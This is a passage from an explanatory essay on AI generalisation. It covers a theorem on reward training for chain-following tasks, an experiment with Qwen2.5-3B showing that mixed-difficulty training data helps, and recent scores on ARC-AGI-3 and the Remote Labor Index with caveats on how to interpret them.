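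- If a fixed share of them start within a few steps of the end, training teaches the model to move forward one link at a time. The time this takes grows only with the square of the chain length, and the skill works from any starting point. (The proof also needs a technical condition on the harder examples, which seems unnecessary in experiments.)
- If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after a time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

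A rough calculation shows why the model learns so little from long examples. If it always moves towards an end but jumps to the other chain on 10% of its steps, it is on the correct chain 82% of the time after two steps. Halving the rate of jumps increases this to 90.5%, so the improvement clearly raises the average reward. After 100 steps, halving the rate improves the model's success only from 50% to about 50.001%. The model still earns a reward half the time, but the reward carries almost no information about how to take a step.

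In their theorem, Ran-Milo and colleagues assume that the model starts out slightly more likely to move forward than backward. They treat this tendency as a skill from pretraining that the reward then amplifies, so even here reward training builds on something the model has already learned.

Another experiment tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had instruction training. The task was to find the value of a variable defined through a series of equations. Training only on the hardest problems, of complexity 15, gave 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that complexity. Training only on very easy problems also failed. Training on a mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6%, even though the test problems were harder than any in training.

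This is much better than the collapse on slightly longer sums described earlier, but the tasks and models differ, so it doesn't show that training with rewards leads to better extrapolation than training on prediction. Frydenlund's next-token models also improved when he mixed paths of different lengths in the path puzzle. In both cases, easier examples gave the model a usable signal, which suggests that the choice of examples matters a great deal whichever objective developers use.

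### Broad tests of finished systems

Systems that combine all these methods have become much more capable in a short time. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive games. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

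The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work on freelance projects that clients had paid for to be at least as good as a human professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

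This progress is strong evidence against the claim that systems which began as next-token predictors must stay confined to familiar tasks, but it isn't evidence of universal reliability. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on 58.7% of the projects, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 covers only that set of games.

Neither test isolates the effect of predictive learning, because the systems also had post-training and, in ARC-AGI-3, see the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers changed both the models and their training between the early and late scores, so we can't attribute the gains to any one factor. Changing the setup alone made a 30-point difference to GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

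A fairer test of prediction would give a base model and its post-trained version the same tools and tasks. Shapira and colleagues compared such pairs without tools, but outside researchers can't make such comparisons for the strongest systems because companies don't release the base versions.
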